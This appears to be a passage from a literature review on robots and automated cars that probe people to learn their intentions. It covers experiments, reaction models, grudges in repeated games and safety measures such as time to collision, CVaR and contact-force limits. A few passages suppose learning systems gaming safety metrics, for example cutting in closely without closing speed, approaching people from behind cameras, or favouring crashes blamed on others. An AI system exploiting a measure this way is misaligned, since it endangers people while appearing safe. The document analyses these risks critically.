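Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested the 2018 planner by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues on human drivers. Twenty people took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each made 40 merges, half with their partner and half with a robot car, but the researchers told them they would meet only each other.

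There were 11 collisions in 400 merges with the robot car and 3 in 400 between people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants spent longer looking at the robot cars than at human-driven ones and generally felt less safe with them. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of certain colours behaved differently, and several described the robot cars as unpredictable or aggressive.

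They also changed their own driving in response. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of a car they distrusted, and seven became more cautious. These changes appeared within a single session and resemble, on a small scale, the commuter learning to close the gap. A simulated driver with a fixed style can't adapt in either way.

Of recent studies, this one comes closest to testing a probing car with people, but the car may not have been probing. The planner can run with or without its reward for information, and the paper doesn't specify which version the participants met. The study also compares a robot car with human drivers, so it can't show whether the same robot car would have been safer if it had only watched.

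Another experiment suggests that hesitation may itself cause people to react. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how 50 people drove through a virtual intersection with three kinds of robot car. One always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human decisions about when to yield. In one layout, when the robot car went first, people braked as the yielding or imitating car came close. With the car that never yielded, they accelerated, because it cleared the intersection quickly. None of the three cars was designed to probe, but if this pattern holds for probes, a tentative movement could cause more braking than a decisive one.

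Human drivers seem to probe one another too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, fitted a model of lane changes to recorded highway traffic. When the model allowed drivers to signal their intentions and test those of others, its error in predicting mandatory lane changes fell by up to 20 per cent. This suggests that a robot car that probes would be doing what human drivers already do, but the study did not measure harm.

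None of these studies had people drive alongside both a probing and a non-probing version of the same robot car. To detect a difference between crash rates of 0.5 and 0.9 per cent with reasonable confidence, researchers would need roughly 6,800 merges with each version, or 340 participants if each person did 20 merges with each. Near misses are more common than crashes, so an experiment that counted them could be much smaller.

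## Whether reactions to a probe can be predicted

All the remedies described so far depend on the robot's reaction model, and that model can be wrong. In the merging example, the car believes that nudging a distracted driver causes a crash with probability 0.01. Suppose the true probability is 0.05. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 seconds, the car expects each nudge to cost it

$$0.3 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 3.0 \text{ seconds}$$

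in penalties and to save 3.6 seconds of waiting, so it nudges. The true cost is

$$0.3 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 15 \text{ seconds}.$$

A larger penalty isn't the obvious cure, because a car that knew the true risk would stop nudging at any penalty above 240 seconds.

Limits on harm fail in a similar way. A car allowed to cause 0.001 crashes per merge would nudge at a third of its merges, as before, and cause 0.005 crashes per merge. A safety filter doesn't use probabilities, but it relies on a correct bound on the most extreme reaction possible. With a closing speed of 8 metres per second and 2 seconds to retreat, a filter that assumes the driver will accelerate at no more than 3 metres per second squared requires a gap of 22 metres. If she accelerates at 5, the car needs 26. Training in simulation doesn't help either if the simulated drivers don't react as real drivers do.

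The car could discover its mistake by counting crashes, but after 100 nudges it would still have about a one-in-five chance of having seen none. A fleet that nudged 1,000 times would have 15 crashes on average instead of 3, which would make the error obvious, but only after the crashes had happened.

### A driver model tested on real traffic

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt a driver model from the work of Sadigh and colleagues and compared it with recordings of highway traffic. In the model, drivers maximise a reward for keeping to a preferred speed, staying in lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Only 40 per cent of its predictions had the right kind of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead. The model also carried out those manoeuvres differently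 from human drivers.

They checked the choice of manoeuvre separately because an average error in metres can hide serious mistakes. A model can wrongly predict that a driver will hit a car in the next lane even when its predicted path is only a metre or two from the one she took.

Siebinga and colleagues didn't measure how much these errors would harm a robot car's driving, and they accept that a controller that can tolerate the mistakes might drive safely with a poor model. A car that replans several times a second can correct many of them. Errors are harder to correct when the car is probing, because it uses the same model to interpret the reaction. When a driver does something the model didn't predict, a car using Bayes' rule attributes the difference to her hidden state, even if the model is wrong.

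### Are people noisily rational?

Many reaction models assume that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual formula, the probability of a reaction $u_H$ is

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R) = \frac{e^{\beta R_H(x, u_R, u_H)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta R_H(x, u_R, u')}}$$

where $R_H$ is the person's reward and $\beta$ measures how rational she is. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches a perfect optimiser.

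The predicted danger is very sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose a driver can brake for a nudge or ignore it, and she values braking 4 points more than ignoring it. The model gives a 2 per cent chance that she ignores the nudge when $\beta = 1$ and a 12 per cent chance when $\beta = 0.5$.

A more basic problem is that people's mistakes aren't always random. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, in small artificial worlds and a driving task, and had a robot infer what they wanted. Some biases made the inference harder and some made it easier. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt the inference much more than the biases themselves did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to see a large one. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that the large reward isn't worth much to her.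 Sadigh and colleagues' model has the same flaw, because it treats distracted drivers as people who care less about crashing.

A robot can use $\beta$ as a warning that its model is wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot estimate $\beta$ as it learns. If a person's actions look random under every explanation the robot has, the right explanation is probably missing.

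Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, built this warning into a safety filter. Their robot car estimates $\beta$ and whether the driver is leading or accommodating the robot. It drops the reactions that are very unlikely under its model and calculates the safe set against the rest. When the driver's behavior stops fitting the model, the estimate of $\beta$ falls, more reactions become plausible, and the filter returns to guarding against everything the driver could physically do. On recorded traffic, it was less restrictive than a filter that always guards against every physically possible reaction.

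However, the warning comes only after the driver has done something surprising. Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that its model fits her. She will brake for a nudge with probability 0.98 if the model fits and 0.5 if it doesn't. When she fails to brake, the car's confidence drops from 90 to 26 per cent. The correction is sensible, but by then the car is already partly in her lane. An ordinary drive beforehand gives little warning, because a driver can fit the model well in normal traffic and depart from it only when nudged.

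### People who fit no type, or change type

A probing robot usually sorts people into a few types. If a person belongs to none of them, more probing can make the robot more confident in a wrong classification. For example, a driver who dislikes robot cars might slow for 4 nudges out of 10 and deliberately close the gap for the rest. The car from the first numerical example classes every driver as either attentive, slowing with probability 0.9, or distracted, slowing with probability 0.2. After the ten nudges, it assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to this driver being distracted. It therefore predicts that she will carry on as before, although she is watching it and may speed up.

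Even a planner with a proof behind it can fail when people break its assumptions, as the one in The Deception Game did in simulation. Modeling more types of people helps, but each added type slows planning, and the designers have to think of it first.

People can also change type. Ji and colleagues, whose robot probes crowds, assume that a stable personality is the only hidden factor in how people move and that nobody tries to influence the robot. They justify assuming stability by arguing that encounters are short. That is reasonable for personality but doubtful for attention, since a driver can look down at her phone in less than a second.

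If a person's type can change, a robot can't finish learning about them. Suppose a car is 98 per cent sure that a regular commuter will yield, but there is a 5 per cent chance that she switches between yielding and not yielding from one encounter to the next. After ten encounters that give it no information about her type, the car's confidence should fall to 67 per cent. Because the uncertainty keeps returning, the total reward for reducing it has no fixed ceiling, and a car with such a reward would have a reason to probe her indefinitely.

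*An exploration strategy facing non-stationary agents* (2017) recommends this kind of repeated testing, which it calls drift exploration, against opponents that switch between patterns of behaviour. An agent that never tests may miss a switch. Testing loses the agent a few points in a game, but on a road each repeat is as risky as the first probe.

### People who learn from the robot

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence against the assumption that a probe leaves the person unchanged. In the study, people met a simulated robot car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car predicted people's reactions with a fixed model, in the style of Sadigh and colleagues, and tried to slow them down, for example by moving in front of them.

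Online, 45 participants chose whether to yield or pass, and another 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The robot car's tactics worked at first, but by the last encounter the online participants passed it more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded anyway. The drivers got further along the road in the same time than they had at first. They had practised without the robot car until they scored like experts, so they probably didn't improve just by learning the controls.

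The car's maneuvers were designed to influence people rather than to learn about them, but a driver who sees the car move into her lane can't tell which purpose it has. Participants earned points for getting ahead, which may have made them more likely to resist than ordinary commuters. Even so, a model that accurately predicted reactions on the first day would have been wrong after a dozen encounters in each setting.

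Sagheb and colleagues then gave the car a model of how people's strategies change. Twenty people drove against this car and two simpler ones, 60 times each. The adaptive car kept influencing drivers to the end. It had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as a car that only added random noise to its movements. Participants found the adaptive car the hardest to predict. In a similar experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone. The drone spent less time retreating when it varied how close it let people come before backing away than when it was predictable.

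These results suggest that a robot could stay effective by acting unpredictably, which is an uncomfortable remedy. Drivers in Scarì and colleagues' experiment disliked unpredictability in a robot car, and one complained that it "didn't know what he wanted to do". Drivers may also find it harder to avoid a robot car they can't predict.

Real traffic also shows signs of adaptation. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo recordings to compare how closely people cut in front of the company's robotaxis and in front of other human drivers.

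| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins recorded | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The difference in median gaps remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cut-ins at similar speeds. They think drivers may be exploiting a car they know will give way, or may have correctly judged that its reliable braking makes a smaller gap safe. The recordings show less danger than the median gap suggests, because the closest cut-ins were rarer in front of Waymo cars. In 91 per cent of cases, the driver who cut in was also going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was not closing at that moment.

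The study didn't follow the same drivers over time, so it can't show that they learned this behaviour. But it shows that reactions to human drivers are a poor guide to reactions to robot cars, which weakens the proposal to build reaction models from recordings of human nudges. Drivers in Broaddus and colleagues' simulator also responded differently to robot cars that yielded than to those that didn't, so a model fitted to reactions to a yielding car may fail once the car starts to probe.

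Pedestrians also test robots. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a real vehicle programmed to play Sequential Chicken, a game in which a car and a pedestrian each choose whether to slow down. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, a person on board could stop it at any time, and the pedestrians took very small steps. On the basis of earlier studies, the vehicle was programmed as if pedestrians would consider a collision as bad as a 100-second delay, but a value of 3 seconds fitted their behaviour best.

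An error of this size would undermine any attempt to deter people. If a pedestrian loses 2 seconds by waiting and a collision is as bad for her as losing 100 seconds, a 2 per cent risk of collision is enough to make her wait. If a collision is only as bad as losing 3 seconds, the risk has to be 67 per cent. The low value is probably because the vehicle was slow and had an operator on board, and it may also mix real collisions with discomfort at being close. The operator had to make an emergency stop three times. The pedestrians all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing whether the operator would stop, and that they wouldn't have been so aggressive without one. Their reaction depended on the safety arrangements, so an experiment made safe enough to run may not show how people would behave without those arrangements.

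None of these experiments measured retaliation, such as a driver blocking a robot car to punish it for an earlier nudge. The closest evidence is that people yield less as they gain experience, but they might do this out of irritation or just to save time.

### Grudges

Game theorists use a simple strategy called grim trigger to model an agent that never forgives. Two players meet repeatedly, and in each round each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. A player who follows grim trigger cooperates until the other player takes advantage once, then never cooperates again.

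Suppose a robot wants to know whether its partner would retaliate, so it takes advantage once as a test. Cooperation is worth 1 point per round more than conflict, and the robot discounts the future by $\gamma = 0.99$ per round. If the partner is a grim trigger player, the test costs

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} = 100 \text{ points}$$

or 99 if the punishment starts in the next round. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the same test costs about 1 point, because the punishment lasts for a single round.

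By watching alone, a robot can't tell a grim trigger player from someone who always cooperates, since both cooperate for as long as the robot does. It can distinguish them only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation if the partner plays grim trigger. If the two types are equally likely, this test provides 1 bit of information and loses the robot about 50 points on average. The test is worth making only if the robot could earn more than 1 extra point per round from a partner who never retaliates.

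The threat of a grudge deters only an agent that cares enough about the future. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calculates how much is enough in a game where mutual cooperation earns 3 points, taking advantage of a cooperator earns 5 and mutual conflict earns 1. The robot should keep cooperating with a grim trigger player if its discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, $\gamma$ must be at least 2/3, because the punishment is milder.

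A car with $\gamma = 0.95$ does not necessarily pass both tests, because its discount applies to every tenth of a second, not to each meeting. If it meets the same commuter once a day, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9999995 per step for the discount factor between meetings to reach 2/3.

In principle, a robot can plan around another agent's grudges by treating that agent's mood as part of the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that if the other agent follows a fixed rule with a limited number of internal states, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. Two of those states could be having been nudged and not having been nudged. If the robot doesn't know the rule, it must act under uncertainty, a harder problem that Hu and Fisac's planner solves approximately for a single encounter.

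Carmel and Markovitch (1998) proposed a game-playing agent that keeps a probability for each of several models of its opponent and judges every action by its long-run effect on both its score and its knowledge. If grim trigger is among the models, the agent can predict before it acts that a probe might end cooperation for good. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this look-ahead did better than other ways of exploring.

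The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) credits them with recognising the problem of safe exploration among other agents, and notes that researchers had given it relatively little attention in the nearly 20 years since. The survey distinguishes the problem from ordinary experimental design, where the cost of each experiment is usually known in advance. Here the robot also has to find out the long-term harm of provoking another agent, and looking ahead becomes exponentially harder in complex settings.

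### Regret when the other side reacts

Theorists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single best action. The standard definition assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way whatever the learner did.

On a hypothetical slip road, drivers let a robot car in within 4 seconds as long as it has never nudged anyone. After one nudge, they never make room for it again, and each merge takes 10 seconds whatever the car does. A car that nudges on its first day has almost no regret under the standard definition, because nothing it does later could shorten its merges. But if it had never nudged, it would have saved about 6,000 seconds over 1,000 merges.

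Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to count this loss. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done, and $a_t$ is its action, the policy regret over $T$ steps is

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, \dots, a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned if it had taken action $a$ from the beginning and everyone had reacted to that.

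They proved that if the other side's memory is unlimited, no learner in their setting can guarantee that its average policy regret will shrink to zero. To see why, suppose the car on the slip road could instead be on a second road, where drivers punish hesitation by always cutting in front of a car once it has waited for them. The car can't tell which road it is on before its first move, and the effects of a wrong move are permanent. Plaut and colleagues' Heaven or Hell problem has the same structure, except that their agent can ask a mentor.

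The guarantee becomes possible if the other agents remember only a limited number of past actions. The learner repeats each action for longer than that memory to see how others respond once they have adjusted. For a robot car, this is a much larger experiment than a single nudge. If commuters remember their last 30 encounters, the car would have to nudge them more than 30 times in a row to learn how they treat a car that always nudges.

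Recent work still assumes that other players forget the past in some way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent responds by a fixed rule to the learner's last $m$ policies. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) criticises such limits on memory as too restrictive and instead requires players to behave similarly after similar histories. A grim trigger player seems to break that condition as well, since two histories that differ only by one early nudge lead it to behave in opposite ways.

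### Learners that exploit each other

People can manipulate a robot that adapts to them. In *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* (2006), Banerjee and Peng studied PHC-Exploiter, a learning algorithm that models simpler learners to take advantage of them, and found that the simpler learners could exploit it in turn. They attributed this to what they call reactivity, roughly how readily a learner responds to changes in the others' behaviour, and argued that no learner can deliberately avoid exploitation.

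A learner that reacts more quickly also reacts more to noise. Suppose an honest driver behaves oddly in one encounter out of ten. A robot car that changes its estimate of her after a single odd reaction will often be wrong. If it waits for three in a row, she will mislead it by chance in only one of every 1,000 sequences of three encounters, but a driver who is taking advantage of the car can do so twice without any response. Banerjee and Peng proposed adjusting this balance from experience, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

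### Predicting other robots

Robots should be easier to predict than people because they follow programs, but a robot rarely has access to another robot's program. *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) presents a planner for robots that share a space, move at the same time and can't communicate. Its main example is a group of Mars rovers that must avoid low ground and one another.

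The planner first learns the terrain with a Gaussian process and, like Shinde and colleagues' explorer, avoids places it might not be able to get back from. It considers only moves for which the lower estimate of the reward,

$$\mu(s) - k\,\sigma(s),$$

averaged over the places it might end up, is above a safety threshold. Here $\mu(s)$ is the estimated reward at place $s$, $\sigma(s)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $k$ sets how cautious the robot is.

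The robot then predicts how the other robots will move. It assumes that they share its goals and that each one mixes two common ways of exploring, one that favours high estimated rewards and one that favours places that might turn out to be very good. From each robot's past moves, it infers the mixture and how randomly that robot acts. It uses cautious estimates of these predictions to calculate, for each possible next move, a lower bound on the probability of avoiding a collision, and rejects moves whose bound is too low. If it rejects every move, it takes the one with the best chance of avoiding a collision.

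The proof shows that, with high probability, the planner's bounds contain the true value of each action to another robot, provided the planner has visited the same places as that robot and the other assumptions hold. Despite the word "safe", the proof does not rule out collisions. The bounds can also be wide. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the proof allows the range for an action's long-term value to be 20 times as wide as the widest range for a single reward.

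In simulation, one rover using the planner shared 100 square metres of real Martian terrain with 19 others that did not try to avoid danger. This rover was safer than the alternatives and collected more reward. When its aim was to explore, it was much safer than a planner that ignored other robots, and it discovered only slightly fewer new places. In a second task, two quadcopters had to carry an item together without drifting too far apart, and the planner again did better than a learner that relied on penalties.

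In both tasks, the lower bound on the probability of avoiding a joint failure only had to be at least 0.7 at each step. The bound is cautious, so the true risk should be well below 30 per cent, but such a threshold would be unacceptable near people. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the planner looks only one step ahead, so it can enter a situation where a collision several steps later is unavoidable. They also call for tests on real robots and describe the shared reward as a strong assumption. That assumption suits rovers on the same mission better than a robot car and a driver who both want the same gap.

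Later methods address some of these limits separately. Tian and colleagues' filter looks further ahead and allows the person and the robot to have different goals, but it assumes that the person's behaviour still helps predict what they will do next. Sagheb and colleagues' car accounts for people changing their strategies in response to it. The researchers tested it with one person at a time, and the calculation becomes intractable as more people are added.

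## Whether a safe probe can be defined

Even a robot that predicted every reaction correctly would need a way to tell which reactions were harmful. The designer has to define harm as something a machine can measure, so that a penalty can subtract it or a constraint can limit it.

Crashes are rare, so counting them is a slow way to measure safety. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) cites an estimate that confirming automated driving is safe would take decades of crash data. A crash count can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) describes a traffic-simulation contest in which a policy that never moves brings the collision rate to zero without being safe. Engineers therefore also use measures that detect danger before a crash happens.

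### Distance and time to collision

The simplest measure of safety is distance. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a moving hazardous part of the robot and anyone in the shared workspace. A robot that keeps this distance can't hit anyone, but its arm can still lunge at a worker and stop just outside the limit, which may startle her.

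Distance alone works badly for cars, because two metres is normal between cars side by side and dangerous between cars nose to tail at speed. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed measuring danger by the time left until two vehicles would collide:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Researchers disagree about how low time to collision can safely go. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of driving tests for AI systems, sets thresholds of 1 second for near misses and 0.5 seconds for unsafe events. *A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.5 seconds for automated cars, because automated cars react faster. That reasoning doesn't apply to probes, because it is usually the human who has to react.

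A probe is meant to detect distracted drivers, but a probing car that stays outside the one-second limit throughout could still leave most of them too little time to avoid a collision. *Highway traffic data* (2019) reports a test-track study of 64 distracted drivers travelling at about 55 kilometres per hour. When an alert came 2.1 seconds before a collision, only 25 per cent of them avoided it.

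TTC also says little about how hard someone must brake. To avoid contact, a driver closing at speed $v$ has to slow down at a rate of at least

$$a = \frac{v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

If a driver is one second from a collision and closing at 2 metres per second, she needs to brake at 1 metre per second squared to avoid it, which is gentle. At 20 metres per second she needs to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage.

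A learner penalised for a low time-to-collision (TTC) can avoid the penalty while still driving dangerously. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) points out that the usual TTC measure counts any gap as safe, however small, if the car behind is no faster than the car in front. A robot car could therefore pull in half a metre ahead of a driver, matching her speed, without penalty. The usual measure also ignores sideways movement, so it might not register a car edging into the next lane.

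*HERMES* (2026) describes an alternative called post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. It works better for crossing paths, but a car that frightens a pedestrian into waiting still scores well, because she reaches the spot long after the car has left.

### When other people prevent the crash

All of these measures partly reflect how well the other person reacted. If a driver brakes hard enough when a robot car nudges towards her, the time to collision may never fall below one second, and the encounter counts as safe because of her skill.

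Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, offer a way to separate the danger from the response. Let $u$ be the circumstances of an encounter, $x$ the strength of the evasive action and $y(u, x)$ the outcome, with a crash whenever $y$ falls below a critical value $y_c$. They grade an encounter by the weakest evasive action that would have prevented a crash:

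$$x_{\min}(u) = \min\{x : y(u, x) \ge y_c\}$$

This suggests defining a safe probe as one after which nobody has to act to avoid a crash. The safety filter in the merging example enforces such a rule by requiring enough room for the robot car to retreat without the driver's help.

However, the theory assumes that a stronger evasive action never causes a crash that a weaker one would have avoided. A driver who brakes harder with a van close behind her may cause such a crash, and she may also brake when she has no need to.

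Near misses can also mislead a learner because they can become less frequent while crashes become more frequent. Davis and colleagues write the expected number of crashes as the number of conflicts (encounters that could have ended in a crash) multiplied by the share of conflicts that do. In early Swedish work at an urban intersection, that share was around one in 100,000. At this rate, a fleet with 100,000 conflicts a year would have one expected crash. If the fleet then learns to halve its conflicts, but most of the remaining 50,000 involve distracted drivers and one in 10,000 ends in a crash, the expected number of crashes rises to five a year.

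The evidence from real roads is mixed. Davis and colleagues cite some studies in which crashes rose as conflicts became more common, some in which crashes fell, and some that found no relation. A study published by NHTSA found that the factors contributing to crashes and near-crashes were strongly related, but that adding near-crashes to the crash data consistently lowered the estimated risk of those factors. A designer who relied on near misses could therefore underestimate the danger of a factor such as distraction.

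### Force, pressure and energy

For robots that may touch people, engineers can set limits on the contact. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), explains that the limits depend on the point at which either pressure becomes painful or an injury such as slight swelling begins. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits on force and pressure for 29 places on the body. It distinguishes clamping, where the robot traps part of the body against something, from a brief impact, after which the person can pull away.

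In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) slowly pressed a probe against 40 healthy men in their twenties. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested clamping and impacts on 112 men and women and proposed new limits. The table gives forces in newtons.

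| Body part | ISO/TS 15066, clamping | Force by which three quarters of Han's group felt pain | Behrens, clamping | Behrens, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 130 | 52 | 60 | 90 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 36 | 40 | 70 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 37 | 60 | 90 |
| Thigh | 220 | 87 | 140 | 200 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 87 | 150 | 250 |
| Tip of the forefinger | 140 | 139 | 150 | 390 |

ISO's limit for the temple is two and a half times the force at which most of these men felt pain. Behrens and colleagues describe most of the ISO limits as preliminary, because they come from unverified figures in older literature. Their own limit for the neck muscle is an estimate, because doctors advised against any test there, as a blow could affect vital nerves.

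The two groups also question whether the onset of pain is the right limit. Han and colleagues would base limits on the most pain a person can bear, which they argue would let robots work faster with little extra risk. Behrens and colleagues cite early evidence that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain, and they call for a debate about allowing forces above the onset of pain.

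Whichever standard designers choose, it was meant for accidents. Behrens and colleagues developed their limits for contact caused by human error or technical failure. A learner that probes by touch could push as hard as the limit allows every time it tested whether a worker would move. It would also have to predict which part of the body it was about to touch. A push of 140 newtons is within ISO's limit for a hand, but it could land on the worker's temple if she bends down.

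ISO (2025) has since moved most of these requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. The rules for separation distance are requirements, set out in a normative annex, but the contact limits are guidance, set out in an informative one. The standard covers workplaces with working adults and excludes service robots and places open to the public, so it sets no limit for a delivery robot that bumps into a child. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists an international project begun in June 2025 to produce a new standard on contact thresholds.

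Kinetic energy is easier to limit than force, because the robot can calculate it before any contact. In the simplified model that Behrens and colleagues used to plan their tests, the peak force of an impact depends on the robot's speed $v$, its effective mass $m$ and the stiffness $c$ of the body part. In terms of the kinetic energy $E$, this gives

$$F \approx v\sqrt{mc} = \sqrt{2cE}$$

The same energy does more harm to a stiffer part of the body. If an abdomen has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a forehead 150,000, the 0.30-joule limit that protected people in the ContactRL handovers would allow a peak force of 77 newtons on the abdomen and 300 on the forehead. The force on the abdomen is below the 90-newton limit that Behrens and colleagues propose, but the force on the forehead is twice their limit there.

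An energy limit is also the same for a padded gripper and a screwdriver tip, although *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* lists the robot's shape among the conditions that determine injury. A heavy arm that slowly pins a hand to a table has almost no kinetic energy, but its motors can keep pressing. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting explicit force limits as well as capping the energy a robot puts into a contact.

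### A safe margin with more crashes

Tail-risk measures such as CVaR can use any of these quantities, and they look at how bad the worst cases are. Wang and colleagues, whose planner requires a wider margin around drivers it doesn't understand, apply CVaR to the clearance between cars. If the car's belief about the clearance follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over the worst 5 per cent is about

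$$\mu - 2.06\,\sigma$$

A learner can improve its worst-case clearance just by becoming more confident. If it expects a clearance of 3 metres and its uncertainty $\sigma$ falls from 1 metre to 0.4, the worst-case clearance rises from 0.94 to 2.18 metres, even though the cars are no further apart.

Their lane-merging tests compared five planners over 500 merges each and show how far a tail measure can differ from a crash count. A negative clearance means the cars had crossed the safety boundary.

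| Planner | Clearance in the worst 5% | Merges with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| RA-MPPI | 2.09 m | 3.2% |
| November 2026 planner | 1.51 m | 1.2% |
| D-MPPI | 0.81 m | 1.4% |
| ID-SMPC | −2.52 m | 1.6% |
| AIG-MPC | −3.02 m | 3.0% |

RA-MPPI had the largest worst-case clearance and the highest crash rate. It crashed only once more than AIG-MPC, although its clearance was more than 5 metres larger. ID-SMPC had a negative clearance and half as many crashes as RA-MPPI. Wang and colleagues conclude that worst-case clearance doesn't fully describe safety.

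An average over bad cases can hide the worst ones. Suppose one planner's 50 worst merges out of 1,000 include 10 crashes, each scored as −1 metre, and 40 merges with 3 metres to spare. Its average over those 50 is 2.2 metres. A second planner never crashes but has only 1 metre to spare in each of its 50 worst merges, so its average is 1 metre. If the minimum acceptable CVaR were 2 metres, the first planner would pass and the second would fail.

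### Harm that none of the measures registers

Suppose a delivery robot rolls towards an elderly man on a pavement to see which way he will step. It moves at 1 metre per second and stops 2 metres away. He steps back, catches his heel on the kerb and breaks a hip. The time to collision never falls below 2 seconds, and the contact force is zero. The designer could add falls to the list of failures, but the robot would then need to predict who is likely to fall.

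Fright is itself a harm, and researchers can measure it to some extent. Zhang and colleagues include comfort, trust and predictability in their account of safety. *Highway traffic data* notes that the time gap to the car in front affects how stressed drivers feel. But signs of fright are hard to score reliably, as the disagreement between Kirschner and colleagues' two observers showed. A learner penalised for such signs might also learn to avoid the penalty by approaching people from behind, where its camera can't see their faces.

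Many measures consider only the robot car's own conflicts, so they can miss a crash between two other vehicles. *AgentDrive*, for example, calculates the time to collision between the robot car and the nearest vehicle ahead. Davis and colleagues quote a broader definition of a near-crash from a large American study of everyday driving. It includes any circumstance in which the car being studied or any other road user needs a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash.

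Even with this definition, the designer has to decide which crashes to attribute to the probe. The harm it adds is

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{probe}) - P(\text{crash} \mid \text{no probe})$$

where a crash can involve anyone nearby. If the van would hit the driver ahead in 1 merge out of 10,000 anyway, and in 3 out of 10,000 after a nudge, the nudge adds 2. The robot car sees only one of the two outcomes each time, so it can't work out the difference from a single encounter.

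Changes in people's habits take longer to appear. The drivers who learned to get past Sagheb and colleagues' robot car changed their behavior over dozens of encounters, so a measure limited to one encounter could not have detected the change. To count it as harm, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with people who had never encountered a probing robot.

### Responsibility for a reaction

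When an injury comes from a person's reaction to a robot's probe, the company behind the robot can argue that the person caused it. Some tests of driving software already take fault into account. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* notes that nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, sets a car's score to zero for any collision in which the car is at fault. If a robot car brakes to test the driver behind and she runs into it, she may well be judged at fault. A learner trained on such a score could learn to prefer probes whose crashes count as someone else's fault.

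The company's argument is weaker for a probe than for ordinary driving, because the car acted to get a reaction. In negligence cases, courts in many countries consider whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. A car with a reaction model estimates the probability of a dangerous reaction before it moves, and a court could ask to see that estimate. That risk might tempt a company to leave rare reactions out of the model, which would make the car more dangerous.

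The person who reacts can still bear some of the blame. A driver who rams a robot car after a gentle nudge has done something no designer should have to plan for. Davis and colleagues' measure offers one way to divide responsibility between the driver and whoever designed the probe. Most of it should fall on the designer if the driver had to brake violently to avoid a crash, and more of it falls on the driver if she didn't need to react at all, though a person who jumps in fright hasn't chosen to react.

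### Consent to being probed

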